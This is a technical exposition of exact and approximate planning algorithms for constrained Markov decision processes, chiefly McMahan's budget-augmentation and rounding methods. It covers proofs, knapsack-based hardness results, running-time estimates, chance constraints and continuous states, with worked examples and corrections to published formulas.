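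Variance shows why the first condition matters. In an example from Chow and Pavone, a first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second step always costs 10, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the second step instead costs 20 after a first cost of 0, the total is always 20 and the variance is 0. With a variance limit below 25, the agent must incur the higher second cost when the first cost is 0. An upper limit on each branch's cost cannot enforce such a constraint, because raising the cost of one branch can bring the policy back within the variance limit.

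The formula for almost-sure constraints is correct for non-negative costs but needs a small correction when costs can be negative. Suppose every reachable next state has a future cost of −2. A next state with zero probability still enters the maximum as 0, so the formula gives 0 instead of −2. The condition f(0, x) = x also fails, since max(0, −2) is 0. Taking the maximum over reachable states only, and starting from −∞ instead of 0, fixes both problems.

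### The augmented process

McMahan builds an ordinary Markov decision process in which the current budget is part of the state:

- An augmented state is a pair (s, b), and the process starts in (s₁, B).
- An augmented action is an action a together with an artificial budget b(s′) for every next state. It is allowed only if cₕ(s, a) plus the combined cost of these budgets, as f and g define it, is at most b.
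- The process moves to (s′, b(s′)) with the original probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a), and the reward is still rₕ(s, a).
- After the last step, the value is 0 if b ≥ 0 and −∞ if b < 0.

The value V̄ of an augmented state follows from the Bellman recursion, with the maximum over allowed augmented actions:

V̄ₕ(s, b) = max [ rₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · V̄ₕ₊₁(s′, b(s′)) ]

The constraint on whole runs is now a condition the planner can check at each step. If no augmented action is allowed, the value is −∞.

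The planner only has to consider budgets that equal the cost of some deterministic policy from some point onward, since a larger budget that no policy uses in full gains nothing. This set is finite. A plan from step h consists of one action and a further plan for each possible next state, so the number of plans satisfies

Nₕ = A · (Nₕ₊₁)ˢ

where the exponent is the number of states S, and N is 1 after the last step. With two states, two actions and five steps, there are already 2³¹ plans, or about 2 billion. Many may have the same cost, but in the worst case the number of budgets is far too large. The reduction therefore gives an exact algorithm that always finishes, though not necessarily in any reasonable time.

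### Why the reduction is exact

The proof has to show that the augmented process loses no reward and never allows overspending. McMahan proves each claim by induction backward from the last step.

For the reward, the claim is that V̄ₕ(s, b) is at least the value of any deterministic policy π that reaches s at step h and costs at most b from there on. After the last step, both the value and the cost are 0, so the claim holds. At an earlier step, suppose π takes action a. The planner can copy π by choosing the same action and setting each artificial budget to the cost that π incurs from that next state:

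b(s′) = Cₕ₊₁(s′) under π

By the recursive formula, the combined cost of this choice equals the cost of π from s, which is at most b, so the choice is allowed. By the induction hypothesis, each V̄ₕ₊₁(s′, b(s′)) is at least what π earns from s′. Adding the current reward and averaging over next states shows that V̄ₕ(s, b) is at least what π earns from s.

For the cost, the claim is that any policy for the augmented process with a value above −∞ in (s, b) costs at most b from there on. After the last step, a value above −∞ requires b ≥ 0, and the remaining cost is 0. At an earlier step, the policy must have chosen an allowed augmented action. Every next state with positive probability must also have a value above −∞, because otherwise the average would be −∞. By the induction hypothesis, the cost from each of these states is at most b(s′). Then

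actual cost = cₕ(s, a) + f over all s′ of [ g(P) · Cₕ₊₁(s′) ] ≤ cₕ(s, a) + f over all s′ of [ g(P) · b(s′) ] ≤ b

The first inequality holds because f never decreases, and the second because the augmented action was allowed. States with zero probability have zero weight, so their costs do not matter.

The first claim, applied to the start state, gives V̄₁(s₁, B) ≥ V\*. The second claim implies that the policy found in the augmented process is feasible, so its value cannot exceed V\*. The two values are therefore equal. If V̄₁(s₁, B) is −∞, the first claim implies that no feasible deterministic policy exists, and the algorithm correctly reports this.

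### A knapsack inside every update

Even with few budgets to choose from, a single Bellman update can be hard, because the planner must choose budgets for all next states together. With n next states and two possible budgets for each, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign them. McMahan points out that the knapsack problem is a special case of this choice.

For example, the earlier knapsack has three items and a limit of 10. Item 1 is worth 10 and weighs 6, while items 2 and 3 are each worth 7 and weigh 5. The first action leads with equal probability to one of three next states, one for each item. In each state the agent can do nothing or take the item, for a reward of three times its value and a cost of three times its weight. The factor of 3 cancels the probability of ⅓, so each item the agent plans to take adds its original value to the mean reward and its original weight to the mean cost.

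With an expected-cost budget of 10, the best artificial budgets are 0 for the first state and 15 for each of the other two. The mean cost is (15 + 15)/3 = 10 and the mean reward is (21 + 21)/3 = 14, which is the value of the best knapsack. Each run reaches only one of the three states, but the planner has to choose among all the items at once.

The earlier knapsack reduction needed one step per item, but this one needs only two steps in total. Finding the best deterministic policy under an expectation constraint is therefore NP-hard even with a horizon of 2, if the number of next states can grow.

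Almost-sure constraints do not have this difficulty. When f is a maximum, the condition becomes

cₕ(s, a) + b(s′) ≤ b for every reachable s′

Each next state can then receive the full remaining budget, b − cₕ(s, a), whatever the others receive. The artificial budget is B minus the cost incurred so far, so this reduces to the earlier method of tracking the running total. The same is true under an expectation constraint when each action has only one possible next state, because the budget doesn't need to be divided.

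### One next state at a time

When the planner must divide a budget, it can do so in a sequence of smaller decisions. McMahan fixes the step h, the augmented state (s, b) and the action a, and numbers the next states from 1 to S. The planner assigns each next state a budget in that order, carrying forward only the partial cost F, which is the combined cost of the budgets assigned so far.

Let W(t, F) be the most that next states t to S can add to the value when the partial cost is F. After the last state, the planner checks the budget:

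- W(S + 1, F) = 0 if cₕ(s, a) + F ≤ b
- W(S + 1, F) = −∞ otherwise

For each earlier state t, with p = Pₕ(t | s, a), the planner tries every possible budget b(t):

W(t, F) = max over b(t) of [ p · V̄ₕ₊₁(t, b(t)) + W(t + 1, f(F, g(p) · b(t))) ]

The value of the augmented state is then

V̄ₕ(s, b) = maxₐ [ rₕ(s, a) + W(1, 0) ]

This gives the same result as checking every division, because choosing the best b(t) and then the best remaining budgets is the same as choosing the best combination. Associativity ensures that the partial cost leads to the correct final cost.

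In the X/Y example, let X be state 1 and Y state 2. If X gets a budget of 0, the partial cost is 0 and Y can get 2, which adds ½·4 = 2 to the value, so W(2, 0) = 2. If X gets a budget of 2, the partial cost is 1 and Y must get 0, which adds ½·1 = 0.5, so W(2, 1) = 0.5. The total value is therefore ½·2 + 2 = 3 if X gets 0 and ½·10 + 0.5 = 5.5 if X gets 2, so the planner gives X a budget of 2.

As in the earlier knapsack tables, the planner saves work by keeping only the best of the divisions that lead to the same partial cost. With 40 equally likely next states and a budget of 0 or 2 for each, at most 41 partial costs can occur at any point.

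The planner first lists the possible partial costs in a forward pass, as it does for running totals. In the worst case, every division has a different partial cost and the planner saves no work. Rounding the partial costs and the budgets keeps both sets small but allows a small overspend.

### Carrying out the policy

The finished policy is a table that lists an action and a set of artificial budgets for each step and augmented state. To use it, the agent keeps track of one number, its current budget:

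1. It starts in s₁ with b = B.
2. It looks up the entry for the current step, state and budget, and takes the action listed there.
3. It observes the next state s′, replaces b with b(s′) and discards the other artificial budgets.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the run ends.

In the example, the agent carries a budget of 2 into X, where it takes the option worth 10, and a budget of 0 into Y, where it takes the option worth 1. The policy depends on the history only through the carried budget. When each action has a fixed cost, the agent does not have to measure what it spends, because the planner has already accounted for it.

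Random costs require a separate artificial budget for each combination of next state and observed cost. These separate budgets resolve the circular dependency in the slow/fast example, where an expectation budget of 1.5 allowed a second fast step after a first cost of 0 or after a first cost of 2, but not after both. The first fast step leaves 0.5 to divide. The planner can set a budget of 1 after a cost of 0 and 0 after a cost of 2, since ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5. The agent then plays fast again only after a cost of 0, for an expected reward of 3 + ½·3 + ½·1 = 5. Swapping the two budgets gives the same expected reward.

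For randomised policies, McMahan replaces each choice of a single action or budget with a linear program that chooses probabilities.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should keep to such a budget. An agent in Y will not reach X on this run, yet its budget is 0 only because the planner allocated the whole budget to X. Haviv objected to this kind of dependence and concluded that the constraint had the wrong form. Chong and colleagues doubt that their adjusted limits would satisfy him, because one could still argue that a constraint should not change with past events. Chow and Pavone instead treat the threshold as part of the state, so a policy that obeys it remains optimal for the state the agent has reached.

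When the budget limits average emissions over many trips, the agent in Y has good reason to keep to its budget of 0. If it ignored X and took the high-emission option, average emissions would be 2, twice the limit.

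## Optimal reward with a small overspend by rounding budgets

The exact method for dividing a budget is slow because it may have to consider billions of budgets, and as many partial costs when it combines them. McMahan limits both numbers by rounding budgets and partial costs up to a grid. The planner also tolerates a little overspending at each step so that rounding never rules out a good policy. This gives a (0, ε)-bicriteria approximation, which loses no reward and overspends by at most ε.

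### The algorithm

Let ⌈x⌉ be x rounded up to a multiple of the rounding unit ℓ, and let c_min and c_max be the lowest and highest possible costs of a single step. As in the exact method, g turns the probability of a next state into a weight, and f combines the weighted costs. For an expectation constraint, the combined cost is the mean.

1. Set ℓ = ε / (1 + (S + 1)H).
2. List the possible budgets, which are the multiples of ℓ from ⌈Hc_min⌉ to ⌈Hc_max⌉.
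3. After the last step, give every state the value 0 if its budget is at least 0, and −∞ otherwise.
4. Work backward from step H. For each state s, budget b̂ and action a, assign a budget b̂(t) from the list to each next state t in turn. Start with a partial cost F̂ of 0, and after each next state replace F̂ with ⌈f(F̂, g(Pₕ(t | s, a)) · b̂(t))⌉.
5. After all S next states, accept the division if cₕ(s, a) + F̂ ≤ b̂ + ℓ(S + 1).
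6. Record the action and accepted division with the highest total of immediate reward and mean future value. The planner finds these with the same table of partial costs as in the exact method.
7. If the start state has the value −∞ with a budget of ⌈B⌉, report that no feasible policy exists. Otherwise, return the policy that starts with this budget.

The planner has to round again after every next state because the weighted budgets rarely fall on the grid. For example, with ℓ = 0.2, a budget of 1.4 weighted by 0.5 is 0.7, which lies between the grid points 0.6 and 0.8.

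The earlier example with equally likely states X and Y illustrates the relaxed comparison. The costly option costs 2 in either state and raises the reward from 2 to 10 in X and from 1 to 4 in Y. With a mean-cost budget of 1, the best feasible policy takes the costly option only in X and earns 5.5 on average. There are at most S = 2 states at any step and H = 2 steps, so ℓ = ε/7.

Suppose ε = 1.4, which gives ℓ = 0.2 and a tolerance of 3ℓ = 0.6 at each step. At the second step, the planner accepts the costly option with a budget of only 1.4, because 2 ≤ 1.4 + 0.6. At the first step, it can then try a budget of 1.4 for both states. X brings the partial cost to 0.7, which rounds up to 0.8, and Y then brings it to 1.5, which rounds up to 1.6. The limit is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the planner accepts. The resulting policy takes both costly options and earns 7 at a mean cost of 2, which is 1 over the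 budget.

With ε = 0.7, the unit is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.3. Each costly option now needs a budget of 1.7, and the partial cost for both is 1.8, which exceeds the limit of 1.3. The planner can therefore take only one of them. It picks the one in X and finds the exact optimum of 5.5.

### Why the planner loses no reward

The proof shows that if the exact planner accepts a division, the approximate planner accepts the same division with every budget rounded up. It uses two properties of the cost criterion:

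- If the budget of every next state rises by at most ℓ, the combined cost also rises by at most ℓ. For a mean this holds because the weights add up to 1.
- Rounding the partial cost after each of S next states adds at most Sℓ altogether. Each rounding adds at most ℓ, and combining the result with further costs cannot magnify the error.

Suppose the exact planner accepts the budgets b(s′) in state s with a current budget of b. Then

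cₕ(s, a) + rounded combination of the ⌈b(s′)⌉

≤ cₕ(s, a) + exact combination of the ⌈b(s′)⌉ + Sℓ

≤ cₕ(s, a) + exact combination of the b(s′) + ℓ + Sℓ

≤ b + ℓ(S + 1) ≤ ⌈b⌉ + ℓ(S + 1)

The tolerance of ℓ(S + 1) therefore consists of Sℓ for the partial costs and one more ℓ for the budgets themselves.

McMahan then proves by backward induction that

V̂ₕ(s, ⌈b⌉) ≥ V̄ₕ(s, b)

where V̂ is the value in the rounded problem and V̄ the value in the exact one. After the last step, this holds because rounding up never makes a non-negative budget negative. At an earlier step, the approximate planner can copy the exact planner's action and round up its budgets. The immediate reward and the probabilities are the same, and by the induction hypothesis every next state is worth at least as much as before. At the start, this gives V̂₁(s₁, ⌈B⌉) ≥ V\*. It also makes the algorithm's "infeasible" report reliable,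 because a value of −∞ in the rounded problem implies −∞ in the exact one.

Without the tolerance, the planner would never overspend but could lose most of the reward. Suppose it uses ℓ = 0.3 in the example, rounds the starting budget down to 0.9 and compares partial costs with the budget itself. The costly option in X then needs a budget of 2.1, which brings the partial cost to 1.05, rounded up to 1.2. This exceeds 0.9, so the planner chooses the free options and earns 1.5 instead of 5.5. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also rounds every charge up and the budget down, but for chance constraints. It proves that the true probability of overspending is then never higher than the probability in the rounded problem.

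### How the overspend adds up

Ordinary approximate planning accumulates errors only over time, but here they also accumulate over the next states within each step. The tolerance of ℓ(S + 1) limits what a single step can add, so a policy with a value above −∞ satisfies

cost from step h onward ≤ b̂ + ℓ(S + 1)(H − h + 1)

The proof again runs backward. After the last step, the remaining cost is 0 and the budget is at least 0. At step h, the induction hypothesis says that each reachable next state exceeds its artificial budget by at most ℓ(S + 1)(H − h). Combining these costs does not magnify the excess, so

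actual cost ≤ cₕ(s, a) + exact combination of the b̂(s′) + ℓ(S + 1)(H − h)

The rounded combination is at least as large as the exact one, and the planner accepts a division only if cₕ(s, a) plus the rounded combination is at most b̂ + ℓ(S + 1). Substituting this limit adds one more ℓ(S + 1), which completes the step.

The policy starts with a budget of ⌈B⌉, which is at most B + ℓ. Its total cost is therefore at most

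B + ℓ + ℓ(S + 1)H = B + ℓ(1 + (S + 1)H)

Setting the excess equal to ε gives the rounding unit in the algorithm's first step, ℓ = ε / (1 + (S + 1)H).

The planner overspends by using tolerance left over from rounding. In the example with ε = 1.4, rounding the partial costs uses only 0.2 of the 0.6 tolerance at the first step, so the planner can overspend by the other 0.4. At the second step there is nothing to round, so the planner overspends by the full 0.6, bringing the total excess to 1.

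### Relative errors and large costs

An additive margin works only if the costs are not too large, because the grid must extend to Hc_max. McMahan therefore assumes that costs are at most polynomial in the input size, and the earlier hardness results show that some such limit is necessary.

For a relative margin, where the cost may reach B(1 + ε), the permitted excess is εB. With a positive budget, the rounding unit should therefore be

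ℓ = εB / (1 + (S + 1)H)

The number of grid points then depends on the ratio of the costs to the budget, so both can be very large if they are similar in size. The published formula divides by B instead of multiplying by it. This makes the grid 100 times finer than necessary when B = 10 and 100 times too coarse when B = 0.1, in which case the proof no longer guarantees the stated margin.

The paper also states that the relative version covers every problem with non-negative costs. This follows for almost-sure and anytime constraints because the planner can discard any action that costs more than the budget. But under an expectation constraint with a budget of 1, the planner cannot discard an action that costs a million, since it adds only 1 to the mean cost if one run in a million reaches it. The planner's grid must then extend to a million times the budget, and the stated running time is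 polynomial only if this ratio is polynomial in the input size.

### Running time

The planner considers H·S states and steps, each with |B̂| possible budgets and A actions. For each combination it works through S next states and up to |F̂| partial costs, and for each of these it tries |B̂| artificial budgets. The total is

H · S² · A · |B̂|² · |F̂|

For one constraint, let Δ = c_max − c_min. The number of budgets is about

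|B̂| ≈ HΔ / ℓ = HΔ(1 + (S + 1)H) / ε

which grows as H²SΔ/ε. The partial costs cover nearly the same range, so |F̂| grows at the same rate. With m constraints, every budget and partial cost is a list of m numbers, so both counts are raised to the power m. Multiplying everything out gives

O( H^(6m+1) · S^(3m+2) · A · Δ^(3m) / ε^(3m) )

where Δ is now the widest cost range of any constraint. The published theorem has S^(4m+2) instead of S^(3m+2), because its proof uses a looser bound on the number of partial costs.

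Either bound is polynomial for a fixed m, but the numbers are enormous even for a tiny problem. Take 10 states, 20 steps, 4 actions and costs between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, the rounding unit is 0.1/221, or about 0.00045, and the grid from 0 to 20 has about 44,200 budgets. The direct count is then

20 · 10² · 4 · 44,200³ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ elementary steps

The published bound gives about 5 × 10¹⁸. The table uses the direct count and assumes a computer that performs a billion elementary steps per second.

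| Constraints | ε | Budgets on the grid | Elementary steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,420 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 8 days |
| 1 | 0.1 | 44,200 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 22 years |
| 1 | 0.05 | 88,400 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 175 years |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 billion pairs | 6 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ years |

With one constraint, halving ε makes the algorithm 8 times slower, and doubling the horizon makes it about 128 times slower. With two constraints, halving ε makes it 64 times slower. The finished policy for one constraint and ε = 0.1 still fits easily in a computer's memory, since its table has about 9 million entries, each with an action and ten artificial budgets.

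For a single anytime constraint, rounding the cost spent so far takes far less computation. Its bound for the same problem is about 1.3 × 10¹¹ steps, or roughly two minutes. The method in this section takes more steps because it must divide the budget among next states, which anytime constraints do not require.

The current budget b̂ matters only in the final comparison, so a planner could avoid some of this work by building one table of final partial costs for each step, state and action, and reusing it for every b̂. This removes a factor of |B̂| and reduces the one-constraint example from 22 years to a little over four hours. McMahan's thesis similarly speeds up his earlier approximation scheme for a single constraint but leaves the running time of the bicriteria algorithm unchanged.

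Problems where each action has few possible next states also need less work. A next state with zero probability leaves the partial cost unchanged, so it causes no rounding error. If every action leads to at most two next states, a tolerance of 3ℓ is enough instead of 11ℓ, and the grid shrinks to about 12,200 budgets. The smaller grid and the reused tables together reduce the time to about four minutes.

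With two constraints, the algorithm would still take about a million years when it reuses the tables, or about a thousand years if each action also has at most two next states. Yet problems with several constraints are among the main cases for which no polynomial-time approximation existed before. The algorithm shows what is possible in polynomial time, but it is not yet a practical planner. The conference paper reports no experiments, and no faster version of the algorithm seems to have appeared since. McMahan acknowledges in his thesis that constrained problems may be easier in practice than in the worst case, and he suggests studying average inputs or worst-case inputs with small random changes.

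### In what sense the guarantee is optimal

McMahan describes the (0, ε) guarantee as optimal unless P = NP, which is true for the whole class of problems that the algorithm covers. With two or more constraints, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a deterministic policy within the budgets, however much reward it gives up, so some overspending is unavoidable. Nor can an algorithm promise more than the optimal reward. The lower bounds also show that the algorithm needs its limits on the size of the costs and the number of constraints.

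For problems in the class with expectation constraints, linear programming finds an exactly optimal randomised policy. For some single-constraint problems, McMahan's earlier scheme stays within budget but loses a little reward. Whether that is preferable to a small overspend depends on the user.

The lower bounds allow a faster running time, which the reusable tables already achieve. They also imply that the time cannot be polynomial in the number of digits in 1/ε unless P = NP. Suppose a knapsack has whole-number weights of up to 50 digits. Dividing the weights and the limit by 10⁵⁰ makes every cost less than 1, and any two different totals then differ by at least 10⁻⁵⁰. An overspend of ε = 10⁻⁵¹ therefore allows no additional selections, so a (0, ε) algorithm would solve the knapsack exactly. If its running time were polynomial in the number of digits, it would solve this NP-hard problem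 in polynomial time.

Some constrained problems remain hard even when a small overspend is allowed. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit the expected future cost after every history that can occur. They prove that if the policy may depend only on the current state, finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard even when it is allowed to slightly exceed these limits.

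### Overspending when costs are harms

When costs represent harm, a user should expect the planner to use the permitted overspend whenever this earns more reward. The excess is systematic, so it does not average out. In the X and Y example with ε = 1.4, the planner chose a policy with twice the permitted mean cost because this raised the reward from 5.5 to 7.

The user can compute how much a policy overspends before using it. The recursive cost formula gives the policy's exact cost, with one calculation for each table entry and each next state. In the 10-state example, this takes about 90 million steps, or a fraction of a second. If the cost is at most B, the policy is feasible and, since it earns at least V\*, exactly optimal.

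If the policy exceeds the budget B, a smaller ε may help. Only finitely many deterministic policies exist, so there is a smallest possible cost above B. Once B + ε is below that cost, every policy the algorithm returns is feasible. But that cost may be so close to B that the planner would never finish in practice with the ε required. Planning with a budget of B − ε is quicker but risks losing much of the reward.

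A small margin can permit a lot of harm when a task is repeated many times. Suppose a delivery robot may injure at most 0.001 people per trip on average, which permits 1,000 injuries over a million trips. A margin of ε = 0.0001 permits another 100 injuries, while ε = 0.1 permits another 100,000 and makes the budget almost meaningless. But reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.0001 makes the published algorithm a billion times slower.

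The same ε applies to every constraint, whatever its units, so a margin of 0.1 might be negligible for litres of fuel but unacceptable for injuries. The user can correct this by rescaling. Multiplying both injuries and their budget by 1,000, for example, reduces a margin of 0.1 to 0.0001 injuries.

Whether a small overspend is acceptable also depends on what happens past the limit. A slightly higher radiation dose may carry only a slightly higher risk, but a car that needs slightly more fuel than it has won't reach its destination.

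A policy can meet an expectation constraint exactly and still leave some people at high risk. Gan and Mandal give the example of a robot that reaches a crowded area. Its average risk of collision may have been acceptable when it set out, but the people around it face the risk that remains once it arrives.

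## Chance constraints, several constraints and continuous states

The probability of an event is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. McMahan's method of rounding budgets limits mean costs, so it can also limit the probability of overspending, provided the planner can determine at the end of a run whether it overspent.

### Probabilities as budgets

McMahan adds the cost spent so far, c̄, to the state and replaces the original cost with a new one. The new cost is 0 at every step except the last, where it is

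1 if c̄ + c_H > B, and 0 otherwise

A cost that equals 1 if a run's total cost exceeds B, and 0 otherwise, has mean P[ Σₕ cₕ > B ] over runs, so the chance constraint becomes an expectation constraint with a budget of δ. An artificial budget is now the probability of overspending that the planner allows from a given future state onward.

In the slow/fast example with B = 2, a fast first step leads to "spent 0" or "spent 2" with equal probability. Playing fast again is safe after "spent 0" but overspends half the time after "spent 2", so playing fast twice requires risk budgets of 0 and ½, which average ¼. With δ = 0.25, the planner can play fast twice and earn 6. With δ = 0.1, the risk budget at "spent 2" can be at most 0.2, so the planner must play slow there and earns 5.

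For the anytime variant, McMahan's formula assigns a cost of 1 at every step where the running total exceeds B. A run that exceeds B at step 5 of 20 and stays above it incurs a cost of 16 instead of 1, which makes the constraint much stricter than intended. Assigning the cost only the first time the total exceeds B fixes this and requires just one extra yes-or-no entry in the planner's state.

### Two margins of error

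The number of possible running totals can double with every step, so the planner has to round them. With McMahan and Zhu's rounding unit of ε/H, the true total is always less than the tracked total plus ε. A run that costs more than B + ε therefore has a tracked total above B. Rounding the probability budgets adds a second error of at most ε, which gives

P[ true total > B + ε ] ≤ P[ tracked total > B ] ≤ δ + ε

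The first margin is an amount of cost and the second is a probability. McMahan uses the same ε for both, but the argument does not require them to be equal.

With B = 100, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, at most 6 percent of runs cost more than 100.01, which is close to what the user asked for. But with the same ε, a limit of one failure per million runs becomes 10,001 per million, so the guarantee is of little use when δ is much smaller than ε.

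A smaller probability margin takes much more computation. With 10 states, 20 steps, 4 actions with fixed costs between 0 and 1, a budget of 10 and both margins at 0.1, tracking the total cost turns the 10 states into about 20,000. McMahan's theorem counts all of them as possible next states, so planning would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ years at a billion elementary steps per second. But because costs are fixed, each action leads to at most 10 of these states. Using this and reusing tables of partial costs, as in the previous section, reduces the time to about 22 hours. A probability margin of 0.0001, suitable for δ = 0.001, would raise it to about 2,500 years.

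### Why the limit cannot hold exactly

In 2024, McMahan wrote that chance constraints make the problem "provably inapproximable". That paper requires a policy that meets the constraint exactly, and finding one is NP-hard no matter how little reward it earns. His 2025 approximation algorithm for chance constraints is compatible with this result because it may exceed both the budget and the probability limit.

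Xu and Mannor prove the hardness result in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011). In their reduction, an agent considers the items of a knapsack problem one by one. Taking an item of weight w earns its value, but the agent then avoids a ruinous loss only with probability 2^(−w). A selection with total weight W′ avoids the loss with probability 2^(−W′), so the agent can reach a target value with probability at least 2^(−W) exactly when some selection reaches that value and weighs at most W.

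With a weight limit of 10, a selection that weighs exactly 10 has a success probability of 1/1,024, while one that weighs 11 has 1/2,048. The difference is about 0.0005, so an algorithm with a probability margin ε larger than this may not distinguish the two. With a weight limit of 100, the difference is about 4 × 10⁻³¹, and an algorithm whose running time grows with 1/ε would take too long to distinguish them in practice.

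The published proof has a gap. Writing out 2⁻ʷ takes about w binary digits, so the translated problem is too long if the weights are large. If they are small, the knapsack problem is easy.

The conclusion still holds, because even checking a given policy is hard. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) proves that deciding whether a random process stays on budget with at least a given probability is PP-complete, even if the process involves no decisions and never returns to an earlier state. The problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Processes with a fixed number of steps never return to an earlier state if the state includes the step number. For example, suppose that step i costs either wᵢ or nothing, with equal probability. The probability of staying within B after n steps is the number of selections of the wᵢ that fit into a knapsack of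 size B, divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it exactly means counting those selections.

### Linear programming with the spent cost

Xu and Mannor also give an exact algorithm for whole-number amounts. If each step's amount is between −K and K, there are at most 2HK + 1 possible totals. They add the running total to the state and solve the linear program for expectation constraints, using the probability of missing the target as the cost. Their constraint is on total reward, but the same method works for a separate cost. In the slow/fast example with δ = 0.1, it finds the randomised policy worth 5.4.

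The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning polynomial in K but not in its number of digits. Xu and Mannor round other amounts to a grid.

Combining their linear program with McMahan and Zhu's rounding gives a randomised policy that earns at least the optimal reward and satisfies

P[ true total > B + ε ] ≤ δ

The second margin disappears because the linear program handles probabilities exactly. The method takes polynomial time if the largest cost is at most polynomial in the input size, and McMahan also assumes this for his algorithm. For randomised policies, the main components of a polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints already existed, although McMahan describes his as the first. His algorithm's clearer advance is that it achieves optimal reward with deterministic policies.

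Khonji, Jasour and Williams had already found deterministic policies for short horizons in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019). In their model, the agent may see only partial observations of the state, and the chance constraint limits the probability of entering a risky state, which ends the run. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even with two steps and full observation.

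Their algorithm lists every possible sequence of actions and observations and treats each sequence that ends in an action as a knapsack item. The item's value is its contribution to the mean reward, and its weight is its contribution to the risk. The planner can select an item only if it has selected the items for the earlier actions in that sequence. Rounding the rewards then gives a plan that earns at least 1 − ε times the optimal reward without exceeding the risk limit.

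This avoids the hardness of feasibility because a constant horizon keeps the number of sequences polynomial. But the running time is proportional to A³ᴴ·O³⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾/ε, where A is the number of actions, O the number of observations and H the horizon. With 4 actions and 10 observations, each extra step in the horizon multiplies the running time by 64,000.

A simpler method replaces the chance constraint with a stricter limit on the mean cost. If costs are never negative and the mean is at most δB, Markov's inequality guarantees that the cost exceeds B with probability at most δ. In the slow/fast example, this limits the mean to 0.2 and the reward to 2.4, less than half of the 5.4 available.

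The loss can also be small. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* simulates a battery in an electricity network, with a limit on the probability of heavy overloads. The best policy under the mean limit earned 4.455, compared with 4.464 for the best deterministic policy under the chance constraint.

That paper's own method satisfies the chance constraint exactly by rounding costs up. It guarantees nearly as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin under the rounded costs. This comparison can exclude a good policy whose cost often ends just below B. The method also relies on a planner that solves the rounded problem, and the paper does not claim that this planner runs in polynomial time.

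### Combining constraints of different kinds

McMahan's vehicle has an anytime limit on fuel, a limit on expected emissions and a chance constraint on wear. To handle all three together, the planner gives each next state three budgets, one for each limit, and combines each kind of budget by its own rule. The state includes the wear so far.

Suppose the vehicle has 10 litres of fuel left, may emit 20 kg on average and may exceed its wear limit with probability 0.1. It considers a road that uses 2 litres, emits 5 kg and leads to clear traffic or a jam with equal probability. The budgets b for the two next states must satisfy

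- fuel: 2 + max(b(clear), b(jam)) ≤ 10
- emissions: 5 + ½·b(clear) + ½·b(jam) ≤ 20
- wear: ½·b(clear) + ½·b(jam) ≤ 0.1

The planner can allow 8 litres both in clear traffic and in a jam, because only one of them will happen. It can allow 12 kg in clear traffic and 18 kg in a jam. It can also reserve the whole wear allowance for clear traffic, with a probability of 0.2 there and 0 in a jam.

As with several constraints of one kind, the number of constraints must stay fixed, because the number of budget combinations grows exponentially with it.

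This restriction also affects anytime expectation constraints, which limit the mean running total at every step. McMahan models them as one constraint per step, so the number of constraints equals the horizon and the running-time bound is exponential in the horizon. However, McMahan lists these constraints among those that can be approximated in polynomial time.

If the vehicle may randomise, the linear program with tracked totals can again do better. It tracks fuel and wear, excludes actions that could exhaust the fuel now or later, and adds one condition each for emissions and wear. The emissions limit and the wear probability then hold exactly, and only the fuel and wear totals need a margin. Each further expectation constraint adds one condition, so the number of these constraints can grow with the problem as long as the number of tracked totals stays fixed.

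### Continuous states

A temperature or a position can take any value in an interval, so a planner cannot list every state. McMahan rounds the state to a grid, which works if nearby states behave alike. His theorem assumes that the state is a single number in an interval of length L, and that a change of x in the state changes

- the reward by at most λᵣ·x
- the cost by at most λ_c·x
- the probability density of any next state by at most λₚ·x

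These are Lipschitz conditions. The planner rounds each state up to a multiple of a grid spacing d and integrates the density over each cell to get the probability of the corresponding grid point.

At each step, rounding changes the immediate reward by at most λᵣd. It also changes the density by at most λₚd across an interval of length L, where the future reward is at most H·r_max. Over H steps, the reward error is therefore at most

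H · d · (λᵣ + λₚ · L · H · r_max)

For an expectation constraint, the cost error has the same form. Using half of ε for this error and half for rounding the budgets gives an (ε, ε)-bicriteria approximation. It can lose some reward because rounding the state, unlike rounding the budgets, also changes the rewards.

McMahan's published grid spacing is too large by a factor of H because it doesn't account for how errors accumulate over the steps. Dividing the spacing by another factor of H restores the guarantee and keeps the running time polynomial.

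The grid can still be very large. With L = 1, 20 steps, rewards and costs of at most 1, all three Lipschitz constants equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires 8,400 states. With 4 actions, the budget-rounding algorithm would then take about 5 × 10¹⁶ years. A grid with the same spacing for both position and speed would have about 70 million states, and the theorem does not cover this two-dimensional case.

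The condition on transitions also excludes deterministic motion, because the next state then has no density. Adding small random disturbances satisfies the condition but requires a very fine grid. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a λₚ of about 2,400, which raises the number of grid states in the example to about 19 million.

Almost-sure and anytime constraints cause a further difficulty because they depend on which outcomes are possible, however unlikely. Suppose a car can skid only below 0 °C, with a probability proportional to the number of degrees below freezing. At −0.001 °C a skid is possible, but a planner that rounds the temperature up to 0 °C will treat a skid as impossible.

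McMahan's error bound for these constraints therefore has an extra factor of 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability on the grid. But a finer grid makes p_min smaller, because each cell covers less of the density. The stated error is proportional to d/p_min, so it may not shrink as the grid gets finer. An intermediate line of the proof has d²/p_min instead, which shrinks if every density is either 0 or above some fixed positive level. That condition also rules out the skidding example.

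The paper's summary of its continuous-state results leaves out chance constraints. A chance constraint's cost jumps from 0 to 1 when the total cost crosses the budget B, which violates the Lipschitz condition. Tracking the total cost also adds a second dimension to the state.

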